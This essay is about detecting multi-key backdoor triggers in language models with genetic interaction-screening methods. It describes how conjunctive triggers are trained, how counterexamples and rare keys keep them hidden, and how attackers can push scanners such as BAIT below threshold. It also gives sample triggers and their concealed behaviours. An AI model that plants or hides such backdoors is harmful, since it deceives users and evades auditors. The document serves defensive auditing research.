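# Searching language models for hidden triggers made of several tokens, using methods from genetic interaction screens

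## Triggers that need several tokens, and the genetic problem they resemble

A hidden trigger, or backdoor trigger, is an input pattern that makes a language model switch to a concealed behaviour it learned in training. Some triggers are a single unusual word, but others have several parts, and the concealed behaviour appears only when all of them occur in the same prompt. Testing suspicious words one at a time may therefore never reveal it. Geneticists have known of a similar problem for over a century, because some traits appear only in organisms that carry a particular combination of gene variants. They have developed screens for such combinations, which use pooling to reduce the work and statistics to filter out chance results. An auditor who suspects a hidden trigger in a model could try using the same methods.

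A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked with vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. In a simple example from that paper, a small model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. Some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agrees with the user's mistake. The trained model corrects users unless a question opens with that phrase, in which case it agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito. This agreement is the trigger's target behaviour. The model reads the phrase as four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon). Its everyday answers give no hint of any of them, so finding the phrase by testing requires guessing it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall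 and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, reach the same conclusion from a multi-year research programme of the US intelligence community: hidden triggers stay dormant during normal testing.

Two rates describe how well a trigger works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the full trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts containing only part of the trigger on which it shows that behaviour. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the second rate in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* because they had noticed that parts of a long trigger often set off the behaviour on their own. They trained BERT, an early language model, to give a fixed verdict on any film review that contained a certain fourteen-word sentence about seeing the film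 with friends at a nearby cinema the weekend before. The whole sentence worked 96% of the time. A shorter version that mentioned only the friends worked 94% of the time, one that mentioned only the weekend 93%, and one that mentioned only the cinema 40%. In a model without the trigger, the same insertions produced the verdict in 6 to 7% of cases. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that two words from a longer trigger can be enough.

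If fragments of a trigger also fire, an auditor can use one to find the rest. Partial firing is also a problem for the attacker, because ordinary users will enter the fragments by accident.

A conjunctive trigger is one without the leak. It fires only when all of its parts are present, which makes it a logical AND. Each part is a key, and the number of keys is the trigger's order, k. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trained a trigger of order two into models that sort short messages by emotion. One key was the word "instantly" in the instruction, the other was "frankly" in the message, and the target behaviour was the label "joy". Given a sad message, a model with a perfect version of this trigger answers as follows:

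| | "frankly" absent from the message | "frankly" present in the message |
|---|---|---|
| "instantly" absent from the instruction | sadness | sadness |
| "instantly" present in the instruction | sadness | joy |

Someone who adds one word at a time starts in the top left cell, moves one step right or down, and sees no change either way.

### How well the AND holds in practice

Models do not automatically learn to require every word of a trigger. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed triggers that join words by "and", "or" or "xor" (exactly one of the two), so that an attacker could use common words without users setting off the behaviour by accident. When they trained models to flag toxic comments using trigger examples that all contained both words, one word alone often set off the behaviour, and the models classified only 20 to 67%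 of one-word inputs correctly. Adding counterexamples, which were one-word inputs with the ordinary answer, raised this to between 94 and 99%.

Huang and colleagues used the same kind of remedy, but put the keys in different parts of the prompt so that neither part looks very odd. With n keys, each present or absent, there are 2^n possible sets. Excluding the empty and full sets leaves 2^n − 2 incomplete sets that the model must be trained not to respond to, which is 2 for two keys, 6 for three and 30 for five. For text, this was not enough, because a model trained on counterexamples with single keys still responded when both keys were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement absent from its training. A key's position had little effect until Huang and colleagues trained the model to depend on it. They then tested all seven ways of getting two keys wrong. (Each key can be missing, in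 the instruction or in the message, which makes nine arrangements, and seven remain after excluding the real trigger and the arrangement with no keys.) An auditor who pasted every candidate word into the message would therefore have activated the first version of this trigger but missed the final one.

The main result comes from LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. The two keys together produced the label "joy" 100% of the time, and none of the seven faulty arrangements produced it more than 2.06% of the time. Examples of the full trigger made up 3% of the training data, and the counterexamples added several more sets of the same size. The same model without any trigger scored 16.5% on the first measure and between 2 and 3% on the second, the false trigger rate. The first is higher probably because it counts messages that are joyful anyway, which the second leaves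 out. The 2.06% is therefore about what ordinary misclassification produces, so an auditor who tested either key alone would have seen nothing unusual.

The results were less clean for the larger LLaMA-30B. Two versions, trained with different amounts of poisoned data, each fired on about half of the prompts with the full trigger. One also fired 39% of the time on the message key alone, while the other fired less than 1% of the time on every faulty arrangement. A search through single words would find the backdoor in the first version but miss it in the second. Even the right pair would need more than one try, since it fires only about half the time. All of these triggers had two keys. Huang and colleagues expected their method to extend to more, but their experiments do not establish how reliably a model would require all the keys when there are four or five.

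Composite triggers have since become standard test material. *LoRAScan* (2026), which presents a detector for poisoned prompts, uses 75 adapters (small sets of add-on weights) from the public benchmark BackdoorLLM. One of the benchmark's attacks is a composite trigger whose parts must appear in a set order. Keys can also be properties of the prompt, such as its length. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) pairs a word with a minimum prompt length.

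### Epistasis

Geneticists call the corresponding situation epistasis, in which the effect of one gene variant depends on which variants are present elsewhere in the genome. Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) define it in nearly these terms in *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, but the word has been used in different ways. Cordell (2002) recounts in *Epistasis* that William Bateson coined "epistatic" in 1909 for a variant that masks another. In Cordell's example, a mouse with a variant for grey hair is grey even if it also carries the variant for black. Ronald Fisher then used the term in 1918 for any departure from the sum of the separate variants' effects, which is close to what statisticians mean by an interaction.

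Cordell's review also contains the case that matches a two-key trigger. A trait appears only in individuals with at least one copy of variant A at one place in the genome and at least one copy of variant B at another:

| | No copy of B | At least one copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of A | no trait | no trait |
| At least one copy of A | no trait | trait |

This table is the same as the one for "instantly" and "frankly" except for the labels. Each variant makes a difference only in carriers of the other. Because this relation is symmetrical, neither variant masks the other in Bateson's one-sided sense.

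A pair of variants can have a large effect even when neither seems to do anything alone, because a variant's marginal effect is averaged over whatever accompanies it. Suppose that one individual in a hundred carries B, independently of A. Then one in a hundred carriers of A has the trait, and nobody without A does. A study of a few hundred individuals could easily miss this difference of one percentage point, and the difference shrinks further as B gets rarer. In the combined table, by contrast, everyone who carries both variants has the trait and nobody else does.

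In some interactions, neither variant shows any effect when tested alone. Suppose a trait appears when an individual carries exactly one of two variants, A and B, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the carriers of A then have the trait, and so do half of the non-carriers. The marginal effect of A is therefore exactly zero, although A and B together determine the trait. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease* (2014) tests detection methods on simulated traits of nearly this kind, in which the variants act almost only through their interaction, and describes them as in some sense harder to detect than traits whose variants also act individually.

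In prompts, likewise, the marginal effect of "instantly" depends on how many of the test prompts already contain "frankly". If none do, the effect is zero, and testing "instantly" in ten thousand more prompts without "frankly" will not help, because the trigger needs both words.

### Combinations that occur and combinations that somebody builds

Geneticists look for epistasis in two ways. In an association study, they record the genotypes and traits of existing individuals and look for variants or pairs of variants that go with a trait. Malaspinas and Uhler (2010), in *Detecting epistasis via Markov bases*, did this with genome-wide data on 685 dogs and linked four pairs of variants to hair length. Such a study is limited to the combinations that occur in its sample. If no dog in the sample carries a pair, researchers cannot learn its effect from the data. Migration and mixing also leave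 groups with different variant frequencies, so a variant that is merely common in a group with a high rate of some disease can look like a cause of it. Balvert and colleagues warn that many searches for epistasis neglect this population history.

In a constructed screen, researchers make the combinations themselves. Yeast is convenient for this because a laboratory can disable one gene, or two at once, and compare how the strains fare. Balvert and colleagues count large yeast screens of this kind as good evidence that epistasis exists. They are much less satisfied with the results in humans, where searches for epistasis have largely failed to explain the inherited variation that single variants don't account for. Yeast differs from humans in many other ways, so the contrast is not a fair test of the two designs, but being able to build the combination being studied is plainly a large advantage.

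An auditor who can send any prompt to a model can insert any two tokens into a carrier prompt (an ordinary prompt that receives the candidate tokens) and compare the answer with the answer to the same prompt without them. The inserted tokens are the only difference between the two prompts, so there is no population history to confound the comparison. A pair that no user has typed also takes no more work to test than a common one.

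An auditor who has only a log of past conversations faces the same problem as with the 685 dogs. Attackers have reason to choose rare words, so that everyday use doesn't set off the trigger, and *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes picking a trigger word for its low frequency in three collections of chat data. If each of two keys appears in one conversation in 10,000, independently of the other, the pair appears in one in 100 million, and a log of a million conversations has about a 1% chance of containing it. The log is more likely to contain triggers like those of Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, which consist of one to five ordinary words that already tend to appear together in users' questions. But confounding then becomes a problem, because words cluster by topic and so do a model's answers. For example, two medical terms may be associated with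 refusals in the log simply because the model refuses many medical questions.

With the constructed screen as the pattern, the terms of the two fields line up like this:

| Genetics | Language model |
|---|---|
| Gene variant | Token or phrase that may be a key |
| Genotype: the variants that an individual carries | Prompt: the tokens that it contains |
| Phenotype: the trait that the researcher measures | Target behaviour |
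| Epistasis in which every variant is necessary | Conjunctive trigger |
| Number of interacting genes | Order of the trigger, k |
| Strain with two disabled genes | Carrier prompt with two inserted candidates |

The analogy is weakest in the phenotype row, because a geneticist running a screen has normally decided which trait to measure, while an auditor may not know what the hidden behaviour is.

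No published study seems to have completed such a screen on a language model, from a list of candidate tokens to a confirmed set of keys, and a renewed search of arXiv at the start of December 2026 found none. The closest work, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), tests one candidate at a time. It took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour followed. One sweep takes about 3.6 million prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 pairings of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. So plain insertion can work, at least when the whole trigger is on the list and the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. But the sweep never tested two candidates together, so with the two-key trigger in LLaMA-7B, neither "instantly" nor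 "frankly" would be expected to rank above thousands of other words.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) tests a model that classifies text as positive or negative and carries the trigger "Tell me seriously". The method ranks three-word combinations by how strongly they push the model towards one of the two labels. The word "seriously" appeared in several of the twenty best candidates. However, the largest score, ignoring sign, was 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.9967 in a clean one, so an auditor could not have used these scores to tell which model had the trigger.

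## Choosing what to measure and what counts as an interaction

Before testing any tokens, an auditor must choose a number to record for each prompt. This number is the readout, written f below. The choice depends mainly on whether the auditor already suspects a particular target behaviour.

### Readouts for a suspected target

The simplest readout is a string match, in which the auditor counts how often a fixed piece of text appears in the answers. This takes little compute, but it misses every answer with different wording. Shen, Cheng and colleagues had this problem in *BAIT* when they compared their backdoor scanner with five other methods. The five scored zero on almost every model under exact matching, so Shen and colleagues switched to BLEU, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps.

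A classifier, which is a second model or a set of rules that judges whether an answer shows the behaviour, recognises reworded answers more reliably, but its results depend on how the behaviour is defined. In one test by Shen and colleagues, the trigger produced one of several paraphrases of "Micheal ! He is the best!", and an answer counted only if it contained both the name and some word of praise. In the two more lightly poisoned models, about half of the answers passed. More than 80% of the failures contained praise but no name, so a rule that required only praise would have given a much higher firing rate for the same models. A classifier can also flag ordinary answers by mistake. If it flags 1% of them, a trigger that fires less often than that will be hard to detect.

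The third option is the log-probability of the target text. The auditor supplies the text and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. This score varies continuously, so it would show a rise in the target's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, whereas a few hundred generated answers would probably not contain the target in either case. But it misses other wordings, just as a string match does, and it requires access to the model's probabilities. The OpenAI interface that Shen and colleagues used returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which would often leave out the target before the trigger fires.

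Some behaviours don't produce a fixed text. The small model that agrees with users' mistakes after "Quartz ledger:" names a different wrong city each time. An auditor who suspects this behaviour can still use log-probabilities by scoring the user's mistake in each carrier prompt.

### Readouts for an unknown target

An auditor with no particular behavior in mind can compare the model's output on the same carrier prompt before and after the insertion. If the model gives the next token v a probability q(v) before the insertion and p(v) after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the probabilities don't change and large when previously unlikely tokens become likely.

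The trouble is that almost any inserted word changes the output, and a strange word may change it a lot simply because the model comments on it. The divergence can also be too small. If the ordinary answer and the concealed one both begin with "The", the first token shows no difference, and the auditor has to compare the outputs further along. (A firing trigger may also affect the entropy of the output and the model's attention, which is more useful for shortening the list of candidates.)

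A trigger with a fixed target text also causes unrelated prompts to receive the same answer. Shen and colleagues built a score that falls as the answers to different prompts converge, and tried it on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The true trigger and target scored 0.1. Four automatic search methods, which had to find both from scratch, were still at about 4.5 after 1,000 steps. The score could have identified the trigger if a search had reached it, but trying to minimise the score did not lead the searches there.

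### BAIT: finding the target before the trigger

Shen and colleagues therefore searched for the target text instead of the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, relies on the fact that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns the order of the words in that sentence. The sentence's opening occurs almost nowhere else in the training data, so once an answer contains it, the model tends to complete the sentence even when the prompt contains no trigger. For a LLaMA3-8B model trained on data with 1% poisoned examples, they calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that each further target token should have an average probability of at least about 0.78.

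The scan works like this:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and put that token at the start of the answer to each prompt.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates. At 1.0 or above, give up on this starting token. At 0.5 or below, add the likeliest token to the answer. In between, take the five likeliest tokens, look one step ahead for each, and keep the one with the most probable successor.
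4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary and keep the best-scoring text. A score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because averaging over 20 prompts gives noisy probabilities. One model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37. With the look-ahead, BAIT chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

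Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, 67 of which carried two-key composite triggers like those of Huang and colleagues. They report an average ROC-AUC (the chance that a poisoned model scores higher than a clean one) of 0.98. The five comparison methods averaged 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5. Because BAIT doesn't search for keys, its scan time depends on the size of the vocabulary and not on the number of keys. A scan took about 290 seconds for LLaMA2-7B models, which have 32,000 tokens, and about 2,400 seconds for Gemma-7B models, which have 256,000.

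BAIT could help a screen by recovering an unknown target, whose log-probability the auditor can then measure while testing candidate keys. The first token or two of the recovered text would probably be the most informative, because the later tokens are likely with or without the trigger.

All this assumes that the target is the same text in every prompt. A trigger that makes the model agree with whatever mistake the user makes has no fixed target text, and a one-word target like "joy" leaves almost nothing to reconstruct. Paraphrased targets fall between these cases and a fixed text. When Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 versions of the target, with 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT's scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528 respectively, below the detection threshold, and the trigger worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT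 detected it with a score of about 0.94.

An attacker who knows the method can also scatter pieces of the target through ordinary training answers to break the link between the target's words. In these experiments, this got a model just under the threshold, at 0.89, but only after the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. It also left other signs, since the model then produced the target without the trigger on 9% of prompts and its score on ordinary tasks fell by a third.

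### The interaction of two or more tokens

With a readout fixed, the auditor measures it four times on the same carrier prompt: with neither token, with A, with B and with both. The interaction is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

The interaction between tokens A and B is the effect of adding A when B is present, minus its effect when B is absent. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) gives the same formula for an unmutated protein, its two single mutants and the double mutant. Measured by firing rate, a perfect two-key trigger, which always fires when both tokens are present and never otherwise, has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Two tokens that raise the rate by 10 points each and by 20 together have an interaction of zero.

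For three tokens, the auditor asks how much the interaction of A and B changes when C is added, which gives

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none).

The pattern, known as inclusion-exclusion, continues for any order k. It uses all 2^k subsets of the keys, with a plus sign if the number of missing keys is even and a minus sign if it is odd.

A perfect three-key trigger again has an interaction of 1. But if C is missing from the carrier prompt, the interaction between A and B is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, and the same is true of the other two pairs when their third token is missing. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that, for mutations, the absence of pairwise interactions does not imply the absence of higher-order ones. An auditor could therefore test every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and still miss a three-key trigger.

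Higher-order interactions are also noisier. If each of the 2^k measurements has an independent error of the same size, the error of the interaction is √(2^k) times as large, which is 2 times for two keys, 2.8 for three and 5.7 for five.

### AND terms and XOR terms

The same arithmetic fully describes how the readout depends on a set of tokens. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) uses the Möbius expansion, which writes the readout for a set S as a sum of terms F(T), one for every subset T of S, including the empty set. Each F(T) is the inclusion-and-exclusion interaction of the tokens in T. For two tokens, it is the four-part formula above, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows. Each term is an AND because it enters the sum only when all of its tokens are present.

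Kang and colleagues applied this to a BERT model that rates film reviews, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, but their joint term is strongly positive. The whole sentence scores +0.98, and deleting "never" lowers the score to −0.96.

For a perfect trigger with keys A, B and C, the Möbius expansion has one non-zero term, F(ABC) = 1.

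The Walsh-Hadamard expansion codes each token as s = +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Its terms are products of these codes, each with its own coefficient. A product is +1 if an even number of its tokens are absent and −1 if an odd number are, so it responds to parity, as an XOR does. Since (1 + s)/2 equals 1 for a present token and 0 for an absent one, the three-key trigger becomes

f = (1 + s_A)/2 × (1 + s_B)/2 × (1 + s_C)/2
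= 1/8 × (1 + s_A + s_B + s_C + s_A s_B + s_A s_C + s_B s_C + s_A s_B s_C).

With all three keys present, the eight terms add up to 1. With any key missing, four are positive and four negative, and they cancel. In general, a pure AND of k keys spreads over 2^k Walsh-Hadamard terms of size 1/2^k, so with five keys there are 32 terms of about 0.03 each. By contrast, an XOR of two keys needs one Walsh-Hadamard term besides the constant, but three Möbius terms (A, B and −2AB).

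The Möbius expansion is clearly better for reporting a conjunctive trigger, but the Walsh-Hadamard expansion can be better for measuring one. Möbius terms are all defined relative to the carrier prompt without candidates, while Walsh-Hadamard terms are averages over all combinations of the other tokens. Poelwijk and colleagues compare the two to Taylor and Fourier series. The averaging gives each key a marginal effect. If a trigger needs A, B and C, and B and C each appear independently in half of the test prompts, adding A raises the firing rate from 0 to 1/4. *SPEX* (2025), which explains model outputs through interactions between parts of the input, fits the Walsh-Hadamard form first because small errors stay small there, whereas the Möbius form can amplify them. The Möbius terms can then be calculated from the fitted function. Measuring all 2^n combinations is impossible for more than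 a few dozen tokens, so practical algorithms rely on most terms being close to zero.

In genetics, the choice of interaction term can decide which interactions a study finds. Batista, Madar and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction models matter*, searched rat and mouse data for pairs of variants that affect body mass index, once with a product as the interaction term and once with an XOR. In the rats the two searches found mostly different pairs, and in the mice almost all the significant pairs came from the XOR. The two terms differ because an animal can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, and the XOR treats two copies like none. The choice matters less to an auditor who records only whether each token is present. If A and B are 1 when their tokens are present and 0 when they are absent, XOR equals A + B − 2AB, so a regression that also includes the single effects gives the same test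 with either term. The choice would matter again if a trigger depended on how often a token is repeated.

### Interactions that come from the scale

Zero interaction means effects add up, and whether they add up depends on the units of measurement. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) describes this as a conceptual difficulty with epistasis, which is undefined until someone specifies what no interaction would look like.

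Suppose each of two tokens multiplies the odds of a refusal by 20, whatever else is in the prompt. On the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), each one adds 3.0 and both together add 6.0. The probabilities look quite different. The table gives them for one carrier prompt that the model refuses 1% of the time and another that it refuses half the time:

| Inserted tokens | Log-odds, first carrier | Probability, first carrier | Probability, second carrier |
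|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.6 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| A | −1.6 | 16.8% | 95.2% |
| B | −1.6 | 16.8% | 95.2% |
| A and B | +1.4 | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| Interaction | 0 | +48 points | −41 points |

In the first carrier the two tokens seem to reinforce each other strongly, and in the second they seem to weaken each other. Both effects arise because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 100%, which the interaction formula counts as an interaction between the tokens. Any two words that make refusal somewhat more likely could produce a hit of this kind, so a screen on raw firing rates may return many ordinary pairs. Divergence from the baseline has a similar defect. For small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change, so two harmless tokens that shift the output in the same direction by the same amount give about four times the divergence of one, rather than the two times expected if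 their effects simply added.

Geneticists call this global epistasis. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) defines it as a case where variants contribute additively to a hidden trait and the observed trait is a curved function of that hidden trait, such as an S-shaped one. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total through a mildly flattening curve. A standard analysis then found interactions of up to four mutations, even though they had built none into the simulation.

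To correct for this, they add up each mutation's average effect, plot the observed trait against the sum, fit a curve, and use it to straighten the relationship before looking for interactions. The relationship was curved in five of the seven published datasets they tested. After the correction, all seven still had significant interactions among three or more mutations, which accounted for 2.2 to 31.0% of the variation.

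Papers still disagree about how much interaction usually remains after fitting a curve. *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences* fitted several protein datasets with a curve and no interactions, and explained 78 to 95% of the mutants' measured effects. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* reanalysed 20 datasets with and without such a curve and concluded that the relationships are simple. A reply, *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected that linearising its own binding data with a logistic curve hardly simplified the best model. Sometimes the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a model with many specific interactions and a model with only a global curve both fit the same antibodies well.

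An auditor is better placed because new measurements are easy to make. The log-odds scale is a reasonable default for a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, and Balvert and colleagues mention the same transformation for yes-or-no traits. Repeating the four measurements in carriers with different baselines helps check the result. If a pair only appears to interact because of the probability scale, the measured interaction will change size or even sign, as in the table. Log-odds calculated from counts are infinite when a token triggers the behaviour in none of the test prompts, but using probabilities taken directly from the model avoids this.

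The scale also affects how well hidden the keys are. Suppose the target has odds of one in a million and each key multiplies them by 3,000. One key gives a firing rate of 0.3%, and both give 90%. This looks like a clean AND when counting answers, but on the log-odds scale each key adds 8.0, so either one would stand out alone. False trigger rates of about 2%, like those of Huang and colleagues, are compatible both with this kind of trigger and with one whose keys do nothing separately. If real triggers are often additive, an auditor with access to log-probabilities could find the keys one at a time, but an auditor without that access would have to find the pair.

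### An interaction measured inside a network

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, applied the pairwise formula to DNABERT-2, a network trained to fill in masked pieces of DNA. They chose ten rows of its weights for their unusually strong activity and set them to zero singly or together. They then measured the network's loss, or how badly it predicts the masked pieces, on 256 stretches of the human genome. They kept the masks the same, so only the zeroed rows differed between runs.

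Deleting one row raised the loss by 0.0218, and deleting another raised it by 0.0064. Deleting both raised it by 2.0400. The interaction is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118, about 70 times the sum of the single effects. A search that deleted one row at a time would have given little reason to look at either.

When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two rows instead of deleting them, the interaction was only 0.0528. If it grew in proportion to the product of the two changes, it would have been a quarter of its full value, or about 0.5. The damage evidently increases steeply, and some of it may reflect a general breakdown of the network under heavy damage, a risk that they acknowledge. They also tried to predict the loss for held-out combinations of rows. Under full deletion, a model with a separate effect for each row explained 58% of the variation, and adding a term for each of the 45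 pairs raised this to 79%. The same pair had the largest term whether rows were halved or deleted. However, none of these models included a global curve, so the comparison doesn't separate a specific interaction from an effect of scale.

This experiment tested weights in a single network, not tokens in a prompt, but it shows that the formula can reveal a strong dependence between parts of a network that look almost irrelevant one at a time. Interactions can also have the opposite sign. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model, deleting one row raised the loss by 287% and deleting another on its own raised it by 2.2%, but deleting both raised it by only 2.1%. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a programming error, so they measured everything again with separate code and got the same values. The second deletion masks the effect of the first, which is epistasis in Bateson's original sense.

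## How fast the number of combinations grows

The interaction formula applies to one set of tokens at a time, so the cost of a screen depends on how many sets there are. An auditor who picks k keys from a vocabulary of V tokens has V choices for the first, V − 1 for the second, and so on down to V − k + 1. This counts each set once for every order in which its members could come up, and there are k! such orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Dividing by k! gives the number of different sets:

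C(V, k) = V(V − 1)…(V − k + 1) / k!

| Order, k | Vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | Shortlist of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^9 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 660 billion |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^14 |

When V is much larger than k, the count is close to V^k/k!. The full vocabulary has about 33,000 times as many triples as pairs, and 25,000 times as many quadruples as triples. Because the count scales with V^k, the shortlist, which is 50 times shorter than the vocabulary, has about 2,500 times fewer pairs and 125,000 times fewer triples.

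The interaction formula for three tokens also uses the readouts for the pairs and single tokens inside each triple. Measuring these adds relatively few prompts, because many triples share them. Testing every pair in the vocabulary takes 5 billion extra prompts, or 0.003% of the number of triples.

### Order, position, repetition and carriers

These counts assume that only the presence of the keys matters. But the composite trigger in BackdoorLLM requires its parts in a set order, and Huang and colleagues' final trigger works only with one key in the instruction and the other in the message. If order matters and there are two possible places, an auditor has to cover 6 arrangements for a pair, 24 for a triple and 120 for a quadruple. The first key has 2 options. The second has 3, since it can go in the other place, or before or after the first key in the same place. The third has 4 and the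 fourth has 5.

Allowing a trigger to consist of the same token twice adds only 100,000 pairs to the 5 billion. Trying every key both once and twice adds more, because it multiplies the number of pairs by 4 and the number of triples by 8. Allowing keys to be phrases adds far more still. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 sequences of that length, which is too many to list as candidates.

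The auditor also needs several carrier prompts. The two-key triggers in LLaMA-30B fired on about half of the prompts that contained them, so a search with one carrier would miss such a trigger about half the time. With five carriers, the chance of missing it falls to about 3% if the failures are independent. Testing every arrangement in two places with five carriers takes 30 prompts for each pair, 120 for each triple and 600 for each quadruple.

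### What an exhaustive search would cost

In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. Its batch mode halves both prices. At the batch rate, tests with 100 tokens in the prompt and 20 in the answer cost $10 per million prompts. The same tests would cost $8 per million at the prices the hosting company Parasail lists for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The model under audit would be a different one, but $10 is a reasonable figure for a small model.

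| Search | One prompt per set | All arrangements, five carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from 100,000 tokens | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Triples from 100,000 tokens | $1.7 billion | $200 billion |
| Quadruples from 100,000 tokens | $42 trillion | $25,000 trillion |
| Pairs from 2,000 tokens | $20 | $600 |
| Triples from 2,000 tokens | $13,000 | $1.6 million |
| Quadruples from 2,000 tokens | $6.6 million | $4 billion |

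With the full vocabulary, exhaustive testing is therefore possible for pairs but not for triples. The triples would also take about 530 years on a system that answers 10,000 prompts a second, even with one prompt per set, while the pairs would take six days. With the shortlist, triples are affordable but quadruples mostly are not. The limits are tighter for a large model. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as Luna, so one pass through the pairs of the full vocabulary would cost $5 million.

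Even if inference prices fell tenfold every year, it would take about four and a half years for testing the triples to cost what testing the pairs costs now. Reading the model's probabilities instead of generating an answer removes the cost of output tokens, but that is only half of the total in this example.

A budget of a million dollars buys 100 billion prompts. With five carriers and all the arrangements, that is enough to test every pair from a list of about 82,000 tokens, every triple from about 1,700, or every quadruple from about 250. To go beyond pairs, an auditor has to shorten the list first or test many candidates in each prompt.

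The 3.6 million prompts in *ToxScreen*'s single-token sweep would cost $36 at this price. Testing all pairs of the same 24,000 candidates, again in 150 carriers each, would take 43 billion prompts and cost about $430,000. That is expensive for a routine check, but not for a serious investigation of a widely used model.

### Why geneticists can test every pair

An association study with a million variants has 5 × 10^11 pairs, 1.7 × 10^17 triples and 4.2 × 10^22 quadruples, according to *A survey about methods dedicated to epistasis detection* (Niel, Sinoquet and colleagues, 2015). That is 100 times as many pairs as in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and testing them at $10 per million tests would cost $5 million. Geneticists still test every pair because they already have the data.

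A program can store each variant as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per person. To find who carries both A and B, it combines the two strings with a logical AND and counts the ones. With eight people:

| | Eight people |
|---|---|
| Carries A | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Carries B | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Carries both | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Is ill | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 |

Programs that search for genetic interactions usually keep separate strings for zero, one and two copies of a variant, with one binary digit per person. A pair of variants therefore has 9 combinations to count, and a triple has 27. Counting is very fast because processors handle many digits at once. *Unlocking Personalized Healthcare on Modern CPUs/GPUs* (Marques, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports counting all 27 combinations for 32 people with 57 instructions, which is about 90,000 instructions per triple for 50,000 people.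 A language model with seven billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 trillion arithmetic operations to read one 100-token prompt, about 16 million times as many.

The slow part of an association study is reading people's DNA and recording their illnesses. Researchers do this once, and each person then provides evidence on all 5 × 10^11 pairs of genetic variants. But a prompt with two inserted tokens provides evidence on only one pair of tokens, so researchers have to run the model again for each pair they test.

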